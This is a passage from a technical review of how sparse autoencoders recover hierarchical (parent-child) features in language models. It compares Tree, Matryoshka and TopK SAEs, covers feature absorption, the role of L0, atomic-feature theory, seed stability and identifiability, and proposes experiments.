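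Estimating d* adds further uncertainty. A probe has to separate corgis from everything else, including other dogs, and the "dog" direction doesn't help distinguish corgis from other dogs. In the worked example, the amount of b alone identifies the child's inputs perfectly, so a least-squares probe would put all its weight on b. The parent's cosine would then be zero, and a correct pair would fail the test. A strongly regularised probe stays closer to the difference between the average activations with and without the child, which is about 0.63a + b here and so includes the parent.

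Cao and colleagues avoided using the child's encoder direction as d* for a similar reason. They show that it ends up nearly orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction. Their probes evidently kept some of the parent's direction, because the time latent was among the latents most similar to the probes for its two related children. But how much a probe keeps depends on how the researcher trains it, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

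### Results for parent-child pairs

To compare SAEs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 possible parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary. They found children for each parent by coverage and, in Tree SAEs, also from the tree, taking the same number by each method. They then trained a probe for each child and accepted the parent-child pair if the decoder directions of both latents were among the five most similar to the probe. This test is strict because a parent chosen at random from about 24,600 latents would be in the top five about once in 5,000 tries.

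The Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than the Matryoshka, TopK and MP-SAEs at L0 values from 32 to 80. They also had more than the Matryoshka SAEs with both smaller and larger dictionaries. Within the Tree SAEs, pairs from the tree were valid slightly more often than pairs found by coverage.

These results partly reflect the Tree SAE's design, since Cao and colleagues chose its loss to make pairs meet the reconstruction condition. They support this choice by analyzing a case with one parent, one child and a single concept to reconstruct. With orthogonal latents and the best activations, their formulas give the following losses.

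| Which latent represents the concept | Standard loss | Tree SAE loss | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child equally | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Child only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A standard loss doesn't distinguish the three cases. The Tree SAE's loss is highest when the parent is unrelated to the child's concept, as with the time latent and the political words. But it is lowest when the parent represents the whole concept and leaves nothing for the child to represent, which also gives a score of zero. A parent with several different children can't match each of them exactly, so sharing is more plausible in a real SAE than in this analysis.

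The comparison is a fair test of whether training achieved its aim, but weaker evidence that the language model contains these pairs. The aim doesn't explain the whole advantage, because a Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct its input from its general latents alone. The firing rule or the training settings must account for some of the difference. The Tree SAEs also contain pairs that fail the reconstruction condition, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

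A smaller experiment avoids the circularity by using TopK SAEs, whose loss does not favour a hierarchy. The researchers paired each of 100 parents with the 20 latents it covered best. At every level of sparsity, pairs with higher coverage met the reconstruction condition more often. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a probe trained on a child's tokens tends to resemble a latent that fires on all of them. Still, the result suggests that coverage finds some real pairs along with the false ones.

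### Language-model judges and random networks

A language model can judge whether two latents have related meanings, as in the evaluations of the HSAE and AG-SAE. Such a judge could reject the pairing of time with political parties. But it evaluates descriptions or examples of text, and its own training already covers the fact that Monday is a weekday. It would therefore approve a link between a clean Monday latent and a clean weekday latent regardless of how the studied model represented them.

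Interpretability scores for single latents have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to identify which marked tokens activated it.

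In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially for the larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The scores were much lower in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network usually gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can still learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe.

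Heap and colleagues found that the latents differed in one respect, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while most latents in random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. This matters for a hierarchy because a parent such as "weekday" has to respond to several words that the model represents as similar.

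Researchers could apply the same control to pairs of latents by training a hierarchical SAE on a randomised copy of the model and counting the pairs that pass. A Tree SAE would still assign parents there, with perfect coverage. If nearly as many pairs also met the reconstruction condition as in the trained model, the trained model's result would be little evidence of a real hierarchy.

The type of randomisation would matter too. Heap and colleagues randomised all the weights in one version and kept the trained word embeddings in another. A hierarchy that disappeared only in the first version would probably come from the embeddings rather than the layers above them. This is plausible because Nava and Wyart reproduced much of the hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors from word co-occurrence alone.

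Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that the gap is smaller for language because its concepts are already sparse in the text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

### Breaking the SAE or its links

Researchers can also keep the trained model and limit what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends training any new type of SAE alongside three baselines whose encoder or decoder is wholly or partly frozen. If a baseline scores about as well as the new SAE, the score is not good evidence that training found meaningful features.

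*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses three damaged SAEs as controls: one with random weights, one with random weights and a threshold adjusted to match a normal L0, and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. It also includes a perfect SAE for synthetic data, whose decoder directions are the true features and whose activations are their true strengths. A hierarchy metric should likewise score the perfect SAE high and the damaged ones low. The pair test might not do this, because in the worked example even the correct pair fails with a least-squares probe.

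Shuffling the links while leaving the latents intact is a more specific control. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they swapped children between WordNet families, but they did not match the real and shuffled families for word frequency, spelling or depth in WordNet. Words in a real family may be more alike in these respects, which could explain part of the difference between the real and shuffled families.

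Another test is to compare the learned structure with an outside taxonomy. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to examine whether vision models organise objects the same way. If the learned tree matched a taxonomy that wasn't used to build its links, that would be good evidence that the tree isn't arbitrary. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a model may have a useful hierarchy that differs from the one people wrote down.

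### Synthetic data with a known tree

Researchers can check every link in a learned hierarchy against the truth only when the data is synthetic. The trees in the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have four levels, and each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The benchmark also includes weak correlations between features, and some features are much more common than others. The average input has 34 active features.

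Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as a lower-bound test. The features are linear directions by construction, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a language model. All five SAE types they tested fell short. Supervised probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best Matryoshka SAEs. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features, but the SAEs don't fully recover it.

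Success on this test is weaker evidence than failure, because the data matches several assumptions of hierarchical SAEs. A child never occurs without its parent, siblings never occur together, and nearly all directions are close to orthogonal. The data also leaves out the case described earlier, in which a rare but very strong child takes its parent's place in a Matryoshka SAE, because parents are always at least as common as their children and average feature strengths only range from 4 to 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right amount of hierarchy, correlation or superposition to include.

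The ranking of SAE types can change even when the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features worst.

| SAE | Mean highest cosine, k = 20 | Mean highest cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

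The two studies measured recovery differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* averages the highest cosine similarity between true and learned features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match latents and features one to one, so several latents can't count as recovering the same feature. The settings also differed. An L0 of 100 is about three times the true value, and at low L0 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which lowered those SAEs' scores. Their result seems more reliable for this benchmark because they used settings chosen for it and tested seven L0 values, with five training runs for each. But the conflict shows that the advantage of a nested loss can depend on training details.

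These scores also evaluate latents one at a time. An SAE could recover both "dog" and "corgi" and still link "corgi" to the wrong parent. A direct test would count the true links a method finds and the false ones it adds. Counting false links requires data in which some or all features have no parent. The benchmark's software lets researchers change the hierarchy, so they could remove it entirely and count the parents a method still reports.

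### Interventions and SAEBench

If the hierarchy exists in the model itself, removing the direction specific to corgis should leave the model treating the animal as a dog, while removing the "dog" direction should affect predictions that apply to every breed. The researcher would have to edit these directions without rerunning the SAE's firing rule. Otherwise, switching off the dog latent would switch off all its children by design, and the difference between the two edits would come from the SAE.

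Existing interventions mostly test whether latents separate concepts, not whether one is the parent of another. In the interventions by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, parent and child directions had the same effect. RAVEL tests for a more selective effect, changing one attribute while preserving others. One example copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A similar test for hierarchies could try to change a dog's breed without changing its species.

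SAEBench includes several such interventions. Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six flat types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing. At L0 values from about 40 to 200, the Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, namely absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. They did slightly worse on the traditional measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Their advantage grew with dictionary size.

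This is indirect evidence that nested losses suit language models. A bias towards the wrong structure should make concepts harder to find and edit, but the nested loss made both easier. In the chess and Othello models, whose board features are mostly not nested, Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage. However, the benchmark scores do not depend on which latent is the parent of which. The tasks involve broad concepts such as profession, gender and language, so an SAE could do well by keeping general latents intact.

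The comparison also leaves out all the methods with explicit parent links, and methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the scores vary considerably between training runs, so small differences between SAEs may be noise.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | One latent fires almost wherever another does | Whether they are related in meaning, and whether a firing rule guarantees the result |
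| Coverage and the reconstruction condition | Both latents also help to represent the child's concept | Whether they are duplicates or parts of a compound, and whether the model uses the link |
| Language-model judge | The link makes sense to a reader | Whether the model represents the relation |
| Outside taxonomy | The structure matches categories that people use | Whether the model has a different hierarchy of its own |
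| Shuffled links or families | The result depends on the actual grouping | Whether word frequency or spelling explains it |
| Random network | The result depends on what the model learned | Whether the links are correct, and whether later layers use them |
| Synthetic data with a known tree | The method can recover a hierarchy of that kind | Whether language models have that kind of hierarchy |
| SAEBench | The latents are useful for finding and separating concepts | Which latents are parents of which |
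| Intervention on parent and child separately | The model uses the general and specific parts differently | Whether the same holds for other links, layers and tasks |

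## Whether larger dictionaries recover parents without a built-in hierarchy

Hierarchical methods address the loss of general latents in a flat SAE as its dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this loss is temporary. They claim that a large enough flat SAE with a suitable limit on active latents will learn one latent for the parent and one for each child, which would reduce the need for a built-in hierarchy.

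### Atoms and uniqueness

Peng and colleagues assume a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has M features, called atoms, and every activation is a sum of at most K atomic directions with non-negative strengths. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atomic directions comes close to cancelling out, so two different sets of K atoms cannot produce the same activation.

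Their uniqueness theorem applies to any dictionary that meets these conditions and reproduces every activation exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least K active directions for some activation, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions in total. If it has M directions and never uses more than K at once, it must be the atomic dictionary. The theorem assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some input and that the atoms' strengths vary freely.

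The earlier example with two colours and two shapes doesn't meet the theorem's richness assumption, because red never occurs with blue and the colour always has the same strength as the shape. The lower L0 of its compound code therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. A strict hierarchy also breaks the assumption, since no input contains "corgi" without "dog", so Peng and colleagues need a separate theorem for hierarchies.

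### Sidewalks and trees

A real SAE usually has fewer latents than the model has features, and it learns from one particular sample of text. Peng and colleagues address this case with their "recovery principle", which they illustrate with a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe the scene in one word instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. This two-word vocabulary uses both words for a lone tree and can't describe a lone sidewalk, whereas the words "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe all three scenes.

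This argument works only if the speaker may use two words for every scene and gains nothing from using fewer. A speaker who wanted short descriptions and had room for a third word in the vocabulary would keep "tree" and "sidewalk" and add "sidewalktree", just as an SAE can lower its L0 by adding compound latents. The recovery principle avoids this by fixing the limit at K, the true maximum number of atoms per input, and scoring only the reconstruction error. This resembles a TopK SAE with the right K, not an SAE with an L1 penalty.

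The theorem states that the SAE recovers an atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the share of inputs that contain the atom, m is the dictionary size and C is a constant. T(m) adds up the shares of all atoms outside the m most common. Recovery means that one latent has nearly the atom's direction and, above some threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more of the common atoms qualify. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible, the strengths must again vary freely, and no atom may always bring another with it.

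The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of m, which is about 360 for 131,072 latents before allowing for C. With the constants in the proof, C exceeds 10^3000 when K is 32, the smallest limit in the experiments, so the theorem guarantees recovery only if the omitted atoms almost never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and report simulations in which SAEs recover far more atoms. The support for the principle at practical sizes therefore comes from experiments.

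### Parents that always come with a child

In the hierarchy theorem, atoms are grouped into families of one parent and two children. Each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child, and neither child may be too rare relative to the parent. If the dictionary has room for three latents per family, the SAE recovers all three members of each sufficiently common family.

Here the theorem covers which inputs each latent fires on, but not the latent's direction. A child latent can subtract some of the parent's direction without changing the reconstructed activations if the parent latent fires more strongly to compensate.

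The reverse trade is absorption. The theorem excludes it because the two strengths vary freely, so the child can be stronger than the parent. Let a be the parent direction and b the child-specific direction, and suppose the child latent has the direction b + 0.5a. On the input 0.3a + 0.8b, the child latent fires at 0.8 and adds 0.4a, which is more than the 0.3a in the input. The parent latent would have to fire at −0.1 to correct this, but activations can't be negative. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the L1 penalty, parent and child have equal strengths, so this problem doesn't arise.

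A family with the parent "pet" and the children "dog" and "cat" shows how much this assumption matters. In this example, the three directions are orthogonal and strengths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The table gives the average squared error when parent and child always have the same strength and when their strengths are independent.

| Latents | Active latents allowed | Equal strengths | Independent strengths |
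|---|---|---|---|
| "pet + dog", "pet + cat" | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "pet", "dog", "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "pet", "dog", "cat" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the strengths are equal, the two compound latents already reconstruct everything, so recovering "pet" in a larger dictionary would not lower the error. When the strengths vary independently, separate latents give a flat SAE lower error, so training favors recovering the parent, but only if the sparsity limit allows two latents to be active at once.

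It is unclear how often language models meet the first condition. "Starts with S" and "short" probably have fairly similar relative strengths each time the word appears, because both come from the same token. The theorem's families are also simpler than real ones. Thousands of words start with S, many of them very rare, and a text can mention a dog without giving its breed.

Peng and colleagues also use the pet family to explain feature splitting. They call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. If the SAE has one latent for the family, that latent learns mostly the parent direction with a little of each child, as in feature hedging, and fires on the whole family. With two latents, the SAE learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn all the atoms, and the general latent returns. They call the temporary loss mesoscale feature splitting,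 and they present the molecular model as a sketch for others to formalise.

### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts, mainly questions and the passages that answer them. The number of active latents increased with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

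They first tested whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. For the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions on the Gemini model and 69.4% on Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. Larger SAEs also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. This is evidence that growing a dictionary doesn't simply replace general latents with specific ones.

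But a matching direction doesn't show that a parent latent still works. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, one latent pointed almost exactly along the direction the largest SAE uses for words starting with "a". It would easily count as a match, yet it fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab", which is the pattern absorption produces. When the researchers matched latents by the correlation of their activity instead, persistence fell to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

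The next test compared five SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and trained on a different collection of text. Any two of them shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. One collection contained the other four, so some pairs of SAEs had training text in common. The SAEs' overlap is still evidence against the shared directions being compounds of features that occur together only in one dataset, but they could be compounds of features that occur together in nearly all text.

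Peng and colleagues tested SAEs on three hierarchies, based on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that best detected it on half of the examples and scored that latent on the other half. The average F1 score at every level of all three hierarchies was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in". No SAE reliably detected the continent from the name alone, so the embedding of a child concept apparently does not always represent its parent.

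Some parent latents did disappear and return. The table shows the share of words that the "a" latent detected for each two-letter beginning.

| Dictionary size | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the largest SAE, each of the four two-letter prefixes also had its own latent, which detected 75–87% of the words with that prefix. A flat SAE can therefore keep a general latent with few gaps alongside specific ones.

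It is less clear that size brought the parent back, because the limit on active latents had also quadrupled. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit, which fits the table for the pet family. If so, the fall and rise are largely an effect of L0 and give little support to the prediction that a larger dictionary alone will restore a lost parent.

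Peng and colleagues looked for parent-child links in the largest Gemini SAE by selecting feature pairs whose activation coverage was high and at least five times the parent's overall frequency. They found 114,762 links, including those in the chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Another chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane, which is closer to nested topics than to an "is a" relation.

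### Different seeds, different latents

Some evidence suggests that larger dictionaries do not recover parents without a built-in hierarchy. Chanin et al. and Karvonen et al. both found more absorption in larger dictionaries. Also, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights do not all learn the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of SAEs trained on the same data and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

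Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. They also found less agreement in larger dictionaries, which they take as a sign that SAEs diverge as they grow.

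The share of agreement can fall while the number of shared latents rises. Peng and colleagues ran their own seed comparison on the Gemini model, using decoder directions only:

| Dictionary size | Shared latents | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

One would expect this if larger SAEs recover a growing core of common atoms and fill the remaining latents in ways that vary between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a study across several models, layers and types of SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

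Their explanation for the unstable latents gives less support to the atomic theory. They found that groups of these latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, although each SAE divides them differently. In a synthetic experiment, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace of a multi-dimensional feature but not the same individual latents across runs. If a feature has no preferred directions within its subspace, the subspace contains no atoms for a larger dictionary to recover.

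### Whether L0 explains the conflict

The embedding results suggest that earlier SAEs may have lost their parent features because they were too sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives independent reasons to think that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of features present in an input.

One experiment used five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but with its L0 lowered to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Its latents for the other four features each took on a component of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

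A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent mixed features, while at 18 many latents were still correct. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same L0. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a low L0 can therefore favour the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

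Absorption fits this account. In the earlier BatchTopK example, the limit on active latents was slightly below the average number of features. With a limit at or above that number, the SAE would have had no need to free latents by absorption. (An L1 penalty rewards absorption at any L0.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 for a language model from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the range Karvonen and colleagues recommend for interpretability is also below 200. A flat SAE may therefore have to give up some interpretability to keep its parent features.

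The estimate of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. At an L0 of 750, the latents' alignment with typical activations suggested that the limit was too loose for some latents and still too tight for others. Like the closest-neighbour cosine, the measure can miss compounds.

L0 also can't fully explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as they raised the limit on active latents. If the SAEs disagreed mainly because the limit was too low, raising it should have increased agreement, at least until it passed the true L0. Longer training did increase agreement, which suggests that some of the unshared latents had not converged.

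### Embeddings and token activations

Other differences between the studies may matter as much as L0. An embedding summarises a whole text, while most SAEs for language models take as input one activation per token from a middle layer. In the prefix test, each text was a single word, which probably contains fewer features than the same word in running text. An L0 limit of 128 may be more than enough for the embedding of a single word but barely enough for a token in the middle of a long document.

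The embedding SAEs also trained on at least 2 billion vectors, with repeats, while Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens in their main Gemma-2-2B experiments. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption only up to about 65,000 latents, a size at which average recovery in the embedding SAEs was just reaching its best values. None of this shows that absorption would decline in a larger SAE trained on token activations. Peng and colleagues list token activations as a natural next step.

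### What identifiability theory proves

Research on identifiability concerns when data and an objective determine a single solution. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same decoder directions and the same latent activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that agreement on decoder directions does not imply agreement on activations, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

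Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which the activations are nearly unique. The main one is that, for any pair of inputs, any combination of the latents active on either input must have roughly the length it would have if their directions were orthogonal. Researchers can check this on a trained SAE, whereas the classical version requires checking every possible set of latents. They also changed the standard TopK SAE, partly by allowing negative activations, and report better stability and lower error.

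Their proof assumes that, for every latent, there is some chance that two inputs share that latent and no other. A strict hierarchy breaks this richness assumption, because two inputs with an active corgi latent would always share the dog latent too. An SAE with absorption can satisfy it, because its corgi latent fires without the dog latent. The theorem could therefore guarantee a repeatable result for the dictionary with absorption but not for the hierarchical one. This fits their definition, which concerns agreement between runs and not the model's true features.

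*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does analyse recovery of the true features, with less encouraging results. It studies a simplified SAE that has no biases and whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. This SAE recovers the features in general only when they are so sparse that an input almost never contains more than one.

In one of their examples, two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, so they nearly cancel. The SAE's input then contains only 0.2 of the first and nothing of the second. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that small sets of atoms never nearly cancel. Cui and colleagues also assume that features occur independently, so their theorems don't cover parents and children, and a setting with one feature per input can't contain a hierarchy.

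### An experiment that would separate the views

The most useful test would vary dictionary size and L0 separately on token activations. Researchers could train flat SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 4,000 to several hundred thousand latents and L0 values from 50 to 400. Each setting would need several seeds and enough data for rare latents to converge. Training a Matryoshka SAE at each setting would show how much a built-in hierarchy still improves the recovery of parents. The main measure should be the share of each child's occurrences on which the parent latent fires, because a latent whose decoder direction matches the parent can still fail to fire on some of them.

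If Peng and colleagues are right, at an adequate L0 the gaps should close as the dictionary grows, or never appear, and the flat SAE should approach the Matryoshka SAE. If absorption is a lasting problem with the flat objective, the gaps should widen as the dictionary grows, at every L0 that leaves the latents interpretable.

A second experiment could test the assumption about strengths by training SAEs on both *SynthSAEBench* and a copy in which the strengths of parent and child are independent, with as many latents as there are features. If the SAEs recovered the parents only in the copy, researchers would need to find out which version is closer to a language model. Linear probes for "starts with S" and for individual words could help by measuring whether the two strengths vary separately from one occurrence of a word to the next.
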